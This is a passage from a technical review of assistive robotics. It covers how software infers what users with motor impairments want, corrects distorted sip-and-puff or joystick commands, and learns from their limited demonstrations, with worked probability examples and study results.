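With distortion, the book is slightly more likely than "nothing". Someone who wants the book tries to push right more often than someone who wants nothing, so more of their pushes get lost, and a run of idle readings is a little more likely. Software can sometimes also recover the command the user meant, but only if the user attempted one.

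The rows for effort lie between the first two. With zero effort the push is easy, and as the effort rises the figures approach those for an impossible push. But a user who stays idle because the push is painful has made a real decision that the book isn't worth the pain. That decision reveals little about whether they would like the robot to fetch the book, since the robot's help would remove the pain. To infer that, the software needs to know the value of the book and the effort of the push separately, but the user's choices depend only on the difference between them.

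Answering questions can be tiring in the same way. Some systems learn preferences by repeatedly asking the user to pick the better of two options, and ten options make 45 pairs. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) argues that judging every possible pair causes severe physical and mental fatigue in users with motor impairments. A user who stops answering halfway through may have no preference among the remaining options or may be too tired to continue, so a robot that treats silence as indifference repeats the joystick error.

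One person can have all three kinds of limitation at once. Fatigue can also make a difficult push impossible, so a choice set measured in a single session may be wrong for part of every day.

### Which choice-set errors do most harm?

Freedman and colleagues ran simulations to find out which mistakes about the choice set matter most. A simulated person chose from a limited set of routes across a 20-by-20 grid, where one corner held a goal worth 2 points and some squares contained lava. The robot inferred from this route how much the person minded lava and extra steps, then planned its own route. It did this twice, once knowing the person's real choice set and once with a mistaken version of it. The regret is the difference between the two scores, judged by what the person really valued.

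The mistakes were sorted by two features. The first was whether the robot's version of the person's options left out routes the person had, added routes the person lacked, or did both. The second was whether the person could actually take the best route overall. Each kind of mistake had 24 randomly generated cases.

| Robot's mistake about the person's options | Best option really available? | Mean regret |
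|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacks | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacks | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

A negative figure means that the mistake helped slightly. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so most mistakes did not change the robot's route. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad mistakes, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7 points.

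Those disasters happen only when the robot both adds better options that the person did not have and leaves out the worse ones that the person avoided. Suppose the person has two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's version of the choice set contains only that route and shorter ones with less lava, the person appears to have picked the worst option. The robot concludes that they like lava and long walks, the opposite of the truth. If the worse route were still in the set, the robot would have evidence that the person was trying to avoid lava.

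The joystick user who wants the book falls in the fourth row. The best input, a right push, exists only in the software's version of the choice set, which also contains everything the user can really do. The user who wants the cup falls in the second row, where the mistake does no harm on average. If this user pushes left once, software that wrongly includes a right push in the choice set gives the cup a probability of 69%, compared with 58% for software that leaves it out. The mistaken software gives the higher figure because it also counts the push as a rejection of the book. Tests that used only cups on the left would therefore show the system working slightly better with the wrong choice set.

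Freedman and colleagues also proved that some of these errors cancel out. If the person would do the same thing with either set of options, and the robot is as likely to leave options out as to add them, the average regret is zero. The user who wants the book does not meet the first condition, since they would push right if they could.

Another of their simulations is closer to the joystick case, because only one option was missing. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, which excluded a route that avoided the lava altogether but ended elsewhere. The robot assumed that the person had considered this route and rejected it, and the regret was 0.67 points.

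The error can also go unnoticed, because a robot that overestimates what a user can do never observes an action outside its choice set. Such an action would prove that the set is wrong and let the robot fall back on some safe behaviour.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers lean towards a large choice set, which makes the disastrous combination less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey take the opposite view for assistive robots and prefer to underestimate what the user can do. Freedman and colleagues' simulations cannot settle this for real users, because the person and the grids were artificial and the choice sets were mostly random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Physical limits are not random, since a wrist that cannot turn right, for example, rules out every movement to the right.

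### Inferring preferences and limitations together

If the software doesn't know what the user can do, it could try to infer that as well. Suppose it starts with a 5% chance that the user cannot push right. After five idle steps, that chance has risen to 25%, and the probability that the user wants the book is 14% instead of 1%. If the starting chance were 50%, the book's probability would reach 43%. Even a small doubt about the user's ability makes the book much more probable, but how much more depends on the starting figure, and the software cannot tell from the idle steps which starting figure is correct.

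Observing more idle steps doesn't solve the problem either. Under the Boltzmann model, an able user who wants nothing still nudges the stick now and then, so someone who sits perfectly still for long enough will look unable to push right, however strong their wrist is.

The difficulty is general. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns what the person wants into what they do. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. They focus mostly on mental limits, such as forgetfulness and false beliefs, but a planner that never produces a push to the right also fits their definition.

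They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. So even a complete record of what someone does, in every situation, rules out no reward function at all. All of these explanations fit the five idle steps perfectly:

- The user wants the book and cannot push right.
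- The user wants nothing and can do everything.
- The user wants the cup but never acts on what they want.
- The user wants to leave the joystick exactly as it is.
- The user hates leaving the joystick alone and always does the thing they like least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, some of the absurd explanations, such as the last two on the list, are among the simplest. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite and acts against their own wishes.

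The robot cannot protect itself by acting cautiously. Applied to this problem, a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that whatever the robot does, some reward function consistent with the user's observed behaviour would make its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

Favouring simple explanations may even make intent inference worse for a user with an impairment. "Wants nothing, can do everything" is a shorter explanation than "wants the book, can do everything except push right", so a robot that favours short explanations would assume that the user has no impairment until it had a reason not to.

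*Preferences and biases, the information argument* states the result more simply. A person's behaviour cannot reveal both their preferences and their biases, because the two together contain more information than the behaviour does.

### Replies to the impossibility result

The first part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a proof. They later claim that the sensible explanation of a person is more complicated than the absurd ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture. Their reasons show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but it could still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour, because human behaviour is itself complicated.

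The argument may also apply too broadly. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and they too could choose an absurd split, in which the starting conditions contain the whole of history and the laws do nothing. That possibility doesn't lead physicists to doubt that simplicity is a good guide. But this objection does not address the mirror images, which an assistive robot cannot easily ignore. Software that only has to predict the user's next input can use any split that fits, but a robot that fetches things has to act on the part that represents what the user wants.

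Armstrong and Mindermann still think inference is possible. People often agree in their judgements of each other's wishes and failings, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. One example is that a person who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail. A follow-up, *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex*, adds that the assumptions can be fairly simple because they only have to work for human beings.

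Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the impossibility result and test how much a robot must assume to get around it. They simulated people with various biases in small grid worlds and trained a neural network to learn how each one planned. In one version, the network was first trained on 7,000 examples labelled with what the person wanted. In another, it had no such labels, and training started from the assumption that people are close to optimal.

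Each method was scored by the share of the maximum reward that a robot earned by acting on what it had inferred. Averaged over all the simulated people, the version with known rewards scored 89.5%, the version that assumed near-optimal people scored 86.4%, and a network that assumed a Boltzmann person scored 79.7%. When Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal starting point from the second version, its score fell to 2.6%, about what the impossibility result would predict.

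When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning calculation scored 98%, while a network that had learned to plan from known rewards scored 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from learning the planner outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, at least with the networks of the time.

Of their two assumptions, known rewards are more promising for assistive robots than near-optimal behaviour. Leaving a working joystick alone is near-optimal only for someone who wants nothing, so software that assumes near-optimal behaviour would again read "cannot" as "does not want" for the user who wants the book. With known rewards, a clinician can ask the user to move towards the book, and the software can record what this user does when their goal is certain.

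*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of known rewards further by learning directly from examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind it, without an explicit theory of how people plan. On simulated robot tasks, the method inferred rewards from arbitrarily poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. But when a user who cannot push right stays idle for five steps, the most accurate inference possible is a tie. The method also requires its later users to behave like the people in the examples, so a network trained on users with full movement would probably read this user's idle steps as "nothing", much as the Boltzmann model did.

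An assistive robot also has to distinguish inability from inexperience, since a new user may avoid a push that they will manage after a week's practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer what someone wants while they are still learning to get it. They prove guarantees for some methods under particular assumptions about how the person improves, and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases. A user who will never be able to turn their wrist to the right does not improve in the way these assumptions require.

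A robot can also infer unknown abilities from known aims. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a robot learns another robot's physical limits by watching it carry an object with a partner. An action the other robot never takes may be impossible or just unnecessary, so the method must assume a rule for how the two robots choose their actions. The partner's movements then provide evidence too, because they compensate for what the limited robot cannot do. A caregiver who always reaches for things on one side of a wheelchair user may give similar evidence about the user's limits.

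## How can a robot recover the command a user meant to give?

When a user puffs too hard into a sip-and-puff device, software can work backwards from the sensor reading to the command the user probably meant, if it has a model of how often and in which direction that user's puffs go wrong. Most shared-autonomy systems instead treat the device's signal as exactly what the user wanted to send. In 2020, Gopinath and colleagues added this inference in an approach they called interface-aware, which models how the device and the user's body alter the intended input.

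The researchers had first run a pilot study to find out why some interfaces are harder to use than others. People used a joystick, a head array or sip-and-puff to play two computer games, one about following a path and one about responding to prompts. When the researchers restricted the joystick and head array to the few commands that sip-and-puff allows, people performed worse with both devices, and the differences between the three interfaces largely disappeared. Much of the difficulty of sip-and-puff therefore seems to come from how few commands it offers, though that may not hold for someone whose breathing is also impaired.

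### From the reading back to the command

Between a user's wish and the robot's movement come the task-level action the user wants, the input they try to give and the reading the sensor registers. The software sees only the reading, so Gopinath and colleagues describe the hidden steps with three probability distributions, which can differ for each user:

- The user's policy, P(a | s), is the probability that the user wants action a when their state of mind is s. The state of mind includes the goal and whatever the user believes about the situation.
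- The user's grasp of the input mapping, P(i | a), is the probability that someone who wants action a will try to give input i. For a user who knows the code perfectly, one input has a probability of 100% for each action.
- The input distortion model, P(m | i), is the probability that the sensor registers m when the user tries to give i.

Bayes' rule combines them:

P(a | m) ∝ P(a) × [sum over all inputs i of P(m | i) × P(i | a)]

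P(a) is the probability of action a before the reading arrived. It is the policy averaged over the user's possible states of mind, weighted by how likely each one is. The sum in brackets is the probability of getting this reading from someone who wanted a.

The sum is necessary because a weak breath and a misremembered code can produce the same reading. For example, a user may need to puff hard to switch modes. If they remember this 95% of the time and otherwise puff softly, 30% of their hard puffs register as soft, and 90% of their soft puffs register correctly, then the probability of a soft reading when they want to switch modes is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.33. A system that takes readings at face value assumes that the user always remembers the code and always produces the intended puff, which makes every such sum either 0 or 1.

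### When the robot should overrule a puff

The software then picks the most probable action and looks up the input that should produce it. If that input differs from the reading, the software intervenes only when its uncertainty is below a set threshold. Otherwise the user's command goes through unchanged.

Gopinath and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread over the options. With two options and probabilities p and 1 − p, it is:

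H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty measure equals 0 when one option is certain and 1 when the two are equally likely. The designer chooses the threshold. A later version for a real robot arm used a threshold of 0.9.

In a simpler case, the same user always remembers the code. The sensor registers a soft puff, the command to move the arm. Before the puff, the software had estimated from the gripper's position that the user would want to switch modes with 80% probability. Multiplying the earlier probability of each intention by the probability that it produces a soft puff gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for switching and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for moving, so the probability of switching falls to 57%. Switching is still the better guess, but the entropy is 0.99, above the threshold of 0.9, so the software lets the arm move. If the earlier probability of switching had been 95%, the products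 would be 0.285 and 0.045. The probability of switching would then be 86% and the entropy 0.57, so the robot would switch modes.

| Chance of switching before the puff | Chance after a measured soft puff | Entropy | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.81 | Moves the arm, since moving is also its best guess |
| 80% | 57% | 0.99 | Moves the arm, because it is too unsure to overrule the reading |
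| 90% | 75% | 0.81 | Switches the mode |
| 95% | 86% | 0.57 | Switches the mode |

Every row has the same puff and the same user error rates. The rows differ only in the prior probability the software assigned to the user wanting to switch. For this user, the software overrules a soft puff whenever that probability is at least 87%, so an apparent correction of the user's breathing also depends on an assumption about what they want.

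That assumption does harm when the user wants something unexpected. Suppose the shortest route to the cup turns at this point, so the software assigns a 95% probability to a mode switch. The user wants to continue a little further to keep the arm away from a laptop, and correctly gives a soft puff. Nine times in ten the sensor registers the puff correctly, but the software replaces it with a mode switch. If the sensor registers it as hard, the mode switches too. The user therefore cannot continue past the turn, however well they control their breath. The software treats their deliberate soft puff as a failed hard one, whereas in the joystick example it treated something the user couldn't do as something they didn't want to do.

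A designer can reduce the problem by making the policy less certain, but the software will then correct fewer real mistakes. If the policy puts the chance at 50% before the puff, the software never overrules this user's soft puffs, so every puff that was meant to be hard but came out soft still moves the arm by accident.

### Measuring one person's errors

The error rates in the example were supplied in advance. To measure a real person's error rates, Gopinath and colleagues used prompted tests, in which the software gives the user an instruction and records what happens.

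One test measured how well users understood the mapping. After training, participants saw a picture of an action, such as a movement in one direction, and had five seconds to choose the input that produces it. They repeated the training and testing until they reached a minimum standard. The other test measured distortion. Participants saw the name of an input, such as "Soft Puff", and had five seconds to produce it through the straw. They had received some feedback while practising but got none during this test. The software's two distributions came from the proportion of each response in these tests.

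Prompts have the same advantage as the known rewards that Shah and colleagues used in training. When the screen prompts a person for a hard puff, the intended command is known, so a soft reading is evidence about their breath rather than their preferences.

The result can help even someone who cannot make a particular input. Suppose a user's hard puffs always register as soft, and the probability that they want to switch modes was 80% beforehand. After a soft reading, the products are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for switching and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for moving. The probability of switching is now 82% and the entropy is 0.69, so the robot changes mode. The user still has to attempt the hard puff. If they have stopped trying because it never works, the software has no input to correct. The same is true if the puff is too faint to register, because the 2020 model has no reading for a failed attempt.

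Short tests also leave the error rates very uncertain. Suppose a user answers 20 prompts for a hard puff and 6 come out soft. The estimated error rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Suppose also that the software thought a switch was 90% likely before a soft reading. If the true rate is 12%, the probability of a switch falls to 55%, which is too uncertain to act on. If it is 54%, the probability is 84%, which would call for a different response. More prompts would narrow the range, but they would also tire the user and so change what the test measures.

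If the software simply counts responses during the test, it gives any error it has not seen a probability of zero, and no evidence from the situation can raise it. A user who never blew when they meant to sip during a calm ten-minute test might do so during a coughing fit, and the software would treat that error as impossible. Giving every unseen error a small probability avoids this.

The error rates also change as the user tires or improves, and Gopinath and colleagues planned to add fatigue and learning to their model.

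### Blocking or correcting

Once the software has classified an input as unintended, it can block the input or replace it with the one it infers the user meant. In the example, blocking the input would keep the arm still and leave the mode unchanged, while replacing it would switch the mode.

Gopinath and colleagues first compared correction and blocking in simulation, with simulated users steering along paths with one to three turns. In 10% to 70% of cases, the simulation replaced the input they should have chosen, or the one they had tried to give, with a random one. Simulated users reached the end in the fewest steps with correction, followed by blocking and then no assistance. The differences shrank when they understood the mapping poorly. When a person often tries the wrong input, the software has little evidence of the command they meant to give, and Gopinath and colleagues concluded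 that users need proper training before they can benefit.

Ten people then used sip-and-puff to steer a simulated robot that could move along two axes and rotate, one movement at a time. Every trial had a prescribed path and final angle, and lasted at most 50 seconds. Each participant completed six blocks of six trials, two blocks for each type of assistance, for a total of 360 trials across all participants.

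With correction, participants finished significantly more trials and ended closer to the target, and their trials were the shortest. Trials took longer with blocking than with no assistance. Gopinath and colleagues think this is because of how the modes were arranged. The robot had three modes in a loop, so two switches in the wrong direction led to the same mode as one in the right direction. Without assistance, someone who switched the wrong way could do it again and reach the intended mode. With blocking, the software rejected every wrong switch, and the user had to stop and work out what it would accept.

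Participants still said that blocking was easier to use than no assistance and helped them finish more efficiently, possibly because a blocked mistake leaves nothing to undo. They strongly preferred correction, which also lowered their scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels.

On successful trials, both kinds of assistance limited people to five mode switches, the minimum for every path. This follows almost entirely from the design, because the software had the prescribed path and could reject or replace any switch that departed from it. The faster and more successful trials with correction are better evidence, but the software's assumption about what the user wanted was always right in this task, whereas a person using a robot in a kitchen has no prescribed path. Gopinath and colleagues do not report whether any of the ten participants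 had a motor impairment.

They suggest blocking for training, because a blocked command shows the user that the input was wrong, and correction for tasks where efficiency matters more than practice, such as crossing a street in a powered wheelchair. They did not test whether anyone learned faster with blocking. Correction may hinder learning, because a user who never notices that their hard puffs are coming out soft has no reason to change how they blow. If the software makes a wrong correction, the user may also think the mistake was theirs.

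### Doing without a model of the user's plans

The policy is also the hardest of the three distributions to obtain. A designer can write it down for a simulated robot on a prescribed path, but Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall point out in *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation* that this is much harder in real life, especially when the user's choices reflect physical limits as well as the task. They kept the two distributions that the prompted tests can measure and replaced the policy with the much weaker assumption that the user does not want the robot to hit anything.

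Their software projects each command a short way into the future. If the gripper would not collide with any known object, the command goes through, even if it looks odd. If the gripper would collide, the software treats the command as unintended and estimates the intended one. It corrects the command if the estimate is certain enough and blocks it otherwise. The 2020 version let uncertain commands through, but here that would cause the collision.

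A simplified calculation shows how a predicted collision takes the place of the policy. Suppose the user whose hard puffs register as soft 30% of the time has the gripper next to a shelf, and the robot detects a soft puff that would move the gripper into the shelf. The software rules out that movement, which leaves three actions: moving the other way with a soft sip, or switching modes in either direction with a hard puff or a hard sip. Assume these are equally likely at first, and that this user's sips register as soft puffs only 1% of the time. The probability that the user meant a hard puff is then 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 94%, so the robot switches modes.

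The real system starts with unequal probabilities, based partly on timing. If a command comes soon after the previous one, or if the previous one was a movement, the software raises the probability that the user meant to repeat it. After a long gap, it lowers that probability.

Nejati Javaremi and colleagues tested this on a seven-jointed JACO arm with two people who had spinal cord injuries in the neck. The participants had to use sip-and-puff to take a cup from a shelf and put it down in a confined space. One was a 40-year-old woman who had driven a powered wheelchair with a joystick every day for 20 years. The other was a 58-year-old man who did not use a powered wheelchair but enjoyed video games. Each did two trials with the assistance and two without.

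| | Woman, no assistance | Woman, assisted | Man, no assistance | Man, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Collisions | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 5 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Mode switches | 34 and 49 | 33 and 61 | 135 and 126 | 171 and 206 |
| Time in seconds | 119 and 167 | 124 and 149 | 455 and 528 | 350 and 351 |
| Workload score | 52.3 | 49.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

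The assistance prevented every collision, as designed, while the four unassisted trials had 13. Neither participant succeeded more often with assistance. The man's trials were 29% shorter with it, but one trial in each condition failed, so that figure mixes finished and unfinished tasks. Each small drop in workload comes from one person and could easily be chance. The man rated the workload very low even in the trials where he hit something five or six times.

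Total mode switches increased for both participants, from 83 to 94 for the woman and from 261 to 377 for the man. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues suggest that the software may have added switches when it corrected commands, or that it may have misjudged what the participants meant. The user needs at least one more switch to undo a wrong guess.

The threshold of 0.9 used by Nejati Javaremi and colleagues may have made wrong guesses more common. They normalise the entropy by dividing it by its highest possible value, which grows with the number of options. Two equally likely actions give a normalised entropy of 1 if they are the only candidates, but 0.63 if there are three candidates and 0.5 if there are four. With more than two candidates, the software could therefore correct a command even when two actions were equally likely. The 57% case in the puff example was too uncertain to correct with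 two candidates, but with four it would score 0.49, and the robot would overrule the user.

The prompted tests also worked less well than they had in simulation. Choosing an input in response to a prompt differed from operating the arm, and participants became confused when they moved from training to testing. The woman's training went smoothly, but the test of how well she understood the mapping confused her, and the resulting models of her memory and her breathing were noisy. The test may have caused some of the errors that the software attributed to her. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues recommend collecting the data while people operate the arm and avoiding abstract tasks such as naming the right input aloud.

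Participants also felt that the robot was getting in their way. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues attribute this to cautious safety settings and to participants not fully understanding what the assistance was doing, and recommend that the robot signal its intentions more clearly. When a user puffs correctly and the arm doesn't move, the user cannot tell whether the straw failed, the software blocked the command, or the arm is in a different mode from the one they thought.

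The new assumption is safer than a guess about which cup the user wants, but it still depends on what they want. People sometimes want contact, and the software will treat pushing a door open, pressing a lift button or steadying the gripper against a table as a collision unless it has an exception for that action. The assumption also doesn't prevent mistakes in open space, such as swinging a full cup sideways after misreading a puff.

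The three researchers also published the work in 2023 as *Experimental Validation of Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*. The journal article, *Task-agnostic and interface-aware handling of unintended interface operation for robot arm teleoperation* (2025), again evaluates the approach through case studies of people with spinal cord injuries. Case studies can reveal problems such as the confusing tests, but a handful of trials is too few to show how much the assistance helps.

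### Learning the distortion from the breath itself

*Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance* (Loke and Argall, 2025) also removes the need for a collision. Its software infers the command the user probably intended directly from the signal in the straw, without a model of the user's plans or of the objects around the robot.

Loke and Argall use a network of gated recurrent units, a type of neural network that processes a signal one moment at a time and keeps a memory of earlier moments. They chose it because it can learn patterns over time and suits small datasets. Timing probably matters a lot for breath, because the pressure of a hard puff passes through the soft range on its way up. A system that uses only the current pressure may therefore register a soft puff before the hard one. This error would be more common when a user builds up pressure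 slowly, but a network that processes the whole rise can learn to tell the two puffs apart.

Because the network models the user and the straw but not the robot, it could in principle work with both a robot arm and a wheelchair. Loke and Argall tested it with a seven-jointed arm and participants with spinal cord injuries, in two versions of assisted control. It reduced collisions, and participants preferred it to the comparison methods for ease and intuitiveness.

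This approach greatly reduces the risk of overruling a user because their goal is unusual, since the software makes no assumptions about the goal. But it also ignores evidence from the situation. In the puff example without a policy, a soft reading is three times as likely to come from a soft puff as from a hard one, so the software would never overrule it. The network can do better only if failed hard puffs differ from real soft ones, for instance in how the pressure rises. If a user's weakest hard puffs are indistinguishable from their soft puffs, the software needs information from something other than the straw.

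### Errors of the body and errors of belief

Users also give the wrong command because they misunderstand the machine. Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine address this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). They assume that a person's commands would be nearly optimal if the machine worked as the person thinks it does. They estimate those beliefs from the person's behaviour, then give the machine the command that would produce the result the person expected. They tested the method in simulation and with twelve participants.

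Suppose a user turns the gripper to the left and then pushes the joystick forwards, expecting the arm to move away from the wheelchair. The arm instead moves left, because it follows the direction the gripper points. If the user does this repeatedly, the software can infer that they expect "forwards" to mean away from the chair, and translate their pushes accordingly. The input distortion model would not detect this error, because the user pushed the stick as intended and the device registered the push correctly. The model of the user's understanding of the mapping could account for it only if the list of actions included "away from the chair".

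Gopinath and colleagues object that this method attributes every poor command to a false belief, and that it lets the software alone issue the commands, based on the intent it has inferred. The first objection is more serious for a user with a motor impairment. If a weak wrist never manages more than half a push, the method has to attribute the half pushes to a belief, perhaps that half a push gives full speed. It would then double the command. The user would get the right help, but the inferred cause would be wrong, and nobody would notice the error from the arm's movements alone.

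The right kind of help depends on whether a user's errors come from a false belief about how the arm moves or from a physical distortion, such as a weak wrist. Showing the user how the arm really moves can correct a false belief, so software designed on that assumption will gradually withdraw its help. If the cause is actually a weak wrist, which may never get stronger, the user could lose help they still need, and a therapist who trusted the diagnosis might prescribe practice that cannot work. If the software instead attributes a beginner's misunderstanding to distortion, it will keep compensating for an error the user could have unlearned in an afternoon.

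Some behaviour distinguishes a false belief about how the arm moves from a motor impairment. A false belief tends to produce the same wrong command whenever the same situation comes up, while a spasm can push the stick in any direction. If an on-screen prompt specifies a full push to the left and the stick moves only halfway, a false belief about the arm cannot explain the shortfall. A steady error in one direction during free driving is harder to attribute, because either cause can produce it.

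Users can also have a false belief about which mode the arm is in, and neither method was designed for this error. For example, a user might give a soft puff to move the arm forwards, thinking it is in forward–back mode when it is actually in left–right mode. Software with a policy like the one in the 2020 study would predict a mode switch here, so it may treat the soft puff as a failed hard puff and switch to forward–back. The user can then puff again to move the arm forwards, even though the software misidentified the error. Participants in the 2020 study could see the current mode on a display, so they probably made this kind of error less often than users would at home.

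### Letting users choose their own signals

All the methods so far take the device's list of inputs as given and work out which one the user meant. For people who control a device with facial gestures, the inputs on that list can themselves be hard or tiring to make. For *AdaptaFace*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people with motor impairments. One woman with spinal muscular atrophy found it hard to lift the corners of her mouth, a movement that facial-gesture software often expects. Another woman, who had had a stroke, said the software recognised her expressions only when she exaggerated them, which tired her.

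With AdaptaFace, users record gestures they find comfortable and choose a command for each. When the software detects one of these gestures on camera, it subtly alters the image before passing it to the gesture recogniser, so that the recogniser registers the standard gesture for that command. The technique comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a computer-vision system misclassify them. Neither the recogniser nor the application needs modification. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that triggering the command directly would be simpler where the application allows it.

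Sixteen people with motor impairments tested AdaptaFace on four tasks. They completed 90.5% of tasks with it and 59.7% without it, and their average workload rating fell from 5.61 to 4.21. These gains are larger than those in the arm studies, but the system's problem was easier because each user had already specified what every gesture meant. The alterations worked much less well on recognisers other than the one used to compute them, so a user who switches software might lose much of the benefit.

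AdaptaFace needs no policy because it doesn't infer the user's goal, but the user must repeat a gesture closely enough for the software to match it with the recording. Someone whose face droops more towards evening could then fail to match a gesture they chose that morning.

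## What can a robot learn from movements limited by the user's body or interface?

Correcting single commands, as in the last section, still leaves the user to steer every task from start to finish. A robot could take over more of the work through learning from demonstration, in which the user shows it a task a few times and it learns to do the task alone. The teacher often moves the arm by hand, which someone with severe paralysis cannot do. Such a user has to demonstrate through the joystick or straw, and the recording then contains features unrelated to the task, such as movements along one axis at a time, or a cup that tilts because the user could not level it quickly enough.

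A robot that imitates a user's recorded movements will also imitate the limits that the user's body or interface placed on them. Jonnavittula and Losey try to avoid this by estimating the user's reward function, so that the robot can perform the task better than the user demonstrated it. Barsoum and colleagues instead correct the recorded motion.

### The spilled coffee

In Jonnavittula and Losey's example, a user wants an assistive arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The user has to keep adjusting the cup's angle while moving it, which is hard with a joystick, and their best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. The robot starts by treating two reward functions as equally likely, "upright", which rewards keeping coffee in the cup, and "spill", which rewards tipping it out.

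To put numbers on this, let the value of an attempt be the share of coffee left in the cup under "upright" and the share spilled under "spill", with β at 5. The user's attempt is then worth 0.25 under "upright" and 0.75 under "spill". Suppose the robot assumes that the user could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The probability of a 75% spill is:

- under "upright", exp(1.25) ÷ [exp(5) + exp(3.75) + exp(2.5) + exp(1.25) + exp(0)] = 3.49 ÷ 207.6 = 1.7%
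- under "spill", exp(3.75) ÷ the same sum = 42.5 ÷ 207.6 = 20.5%

Bayes' rule gives "upright" 7.6%. Now suppose the robot knows that this user could only have spilled 75% or 100%:

- under "upright", 3.49 ÷ (3.49 + 1) = 78%
- under "spill", 42.5 ÷ (42.5 + 148.4) = 22%

"Upright" now gets 78% because the robot's estimate of the choice set changed, even though the user did the same thing both times. This is the same error as in the joystick example, applied to a whole movement.

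More demonstrations make the mistaken robot worse. For N demonstrations, the rule is:

b(r) ∝ P(r) × exp(β × total reward of the demonstrations under r) ÷ [sum over the choice set of exp(β × reward under r)]^N

P(r) is the prior probability of reward function r. The sum over the choice set is raised to the power N, so the effect of a mistake about the set compounds as N grows. After three attempts that each spill 75%, the robot that assumes five options assigns "upright" a probability below 0.1%, while the robot that assumes two options assigns it 98%.

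### Four propositions about getting the choice set wrong

A robot will never know a user's choice set exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it is better to overestimate or underestimate the set. Their analysis assumes a perfectly rational user, who always gives the best demonstration in their choice set (β → ∞ in the Boltzmann model). It also assumes that the robot's estimate of the set includes the observed demonstration, and that no two demonstrations have exactly the same reward. The probability of a demonstration under a given reward function is then 1 if it is the best in the set and 0 otherwise, so each demonstration either rules out a reward function or is consistent with it.

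They measure the robot's confidence by the entropy of its belief and compare it with that of an ideal learner who knows the true choice set. A robot with less entropy than the ideal learner is risk-seeking, and one with more is risk-averse. They then prove four propositions:

1. Overestimating what the user can do makes the robot risk-seeking, and underestimating it makes the robot risk-averse. Each extra option may beat the demonstration under some reward function and so rule that function out. Removing options can only bring reward functions back.
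2. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the user becomes certain of the wrong reward function. An option the user doesn't have may beat the demonstration under the user's true reward function, while the demonstration is still the best option under a different one.
3. In the worst case, a robot that underestimates the user learns nothing. If its choice set contains only the demonstration, that demonstration is the best option under every reward function, and the belief stays where it started.
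4. The robot cannot simply wait for the user to reveal the choice set. People demonstrate what they want the robot to do, so they seldom show the bad options they could also have produced.

The fourth proposition drops the assumption of perfect rationality, since a perfectly rational user would never show a bad option at all. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the user has K options, the probability of seeing the worst one within N demonstrations is at most:

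1 − [(K − 2 + exp(β)) ÷ (K − 1 + exp(β))]^N

Jonnavittula and Losey describe a user who can either tilt a cup or turn it upside down. With β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance that 50 demonstrations will include one where the cup is turned upside down. A 50% chance of seeing one would require at least 104 demonstrations, far too many for someone who controls the robot by breath.

The first three propositions rest on the fact that the best option in a large set is still the best after some of the others are removed. A robot that underestimates the range of movements available to a perfectly rational user can therefore never rule out what that user wants, whereas one that overestimates it might. But a robot that underestimates the range may also learn nothing, even after the user has spent a tiring half-hour on demonstrations.

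Freedman and colleagues recommend leaning towards a larger choice set, but losses in their simulations were worst when the set both left out real options and included impossible ones. A method for building a small choice set therefore also has to exclude impossible options.

### Building a smaller choice set

Jonnavittula and Losey start with the demonstrations and generate three kinds of similar or simpler alternatives, assuming that anyone who managed the demonstration could have managed these too.

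Noisy alternatives are versions of the demonstrated path with small random deformations, such as a user might cause by briefly pressing the joystick up instead of right.

Sparse alternatives reach a similar result with fewer commands. If U is the sequence of commands and g(U) is the path it produces, the method looks for the U that minimises:

‖demonstrated path − g(U)‖² + λ × (total size of all commands)²

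The first term keeps the new path close to the old one, and the second penalises effort. In the coffee task, a sparse version might leave out the small rotations that kept the cup from tipping further, so the arm would still cross the table but spill more. Compared with that version, the user's extra effort in making those rotations is evidence that they wanted the cup upright.

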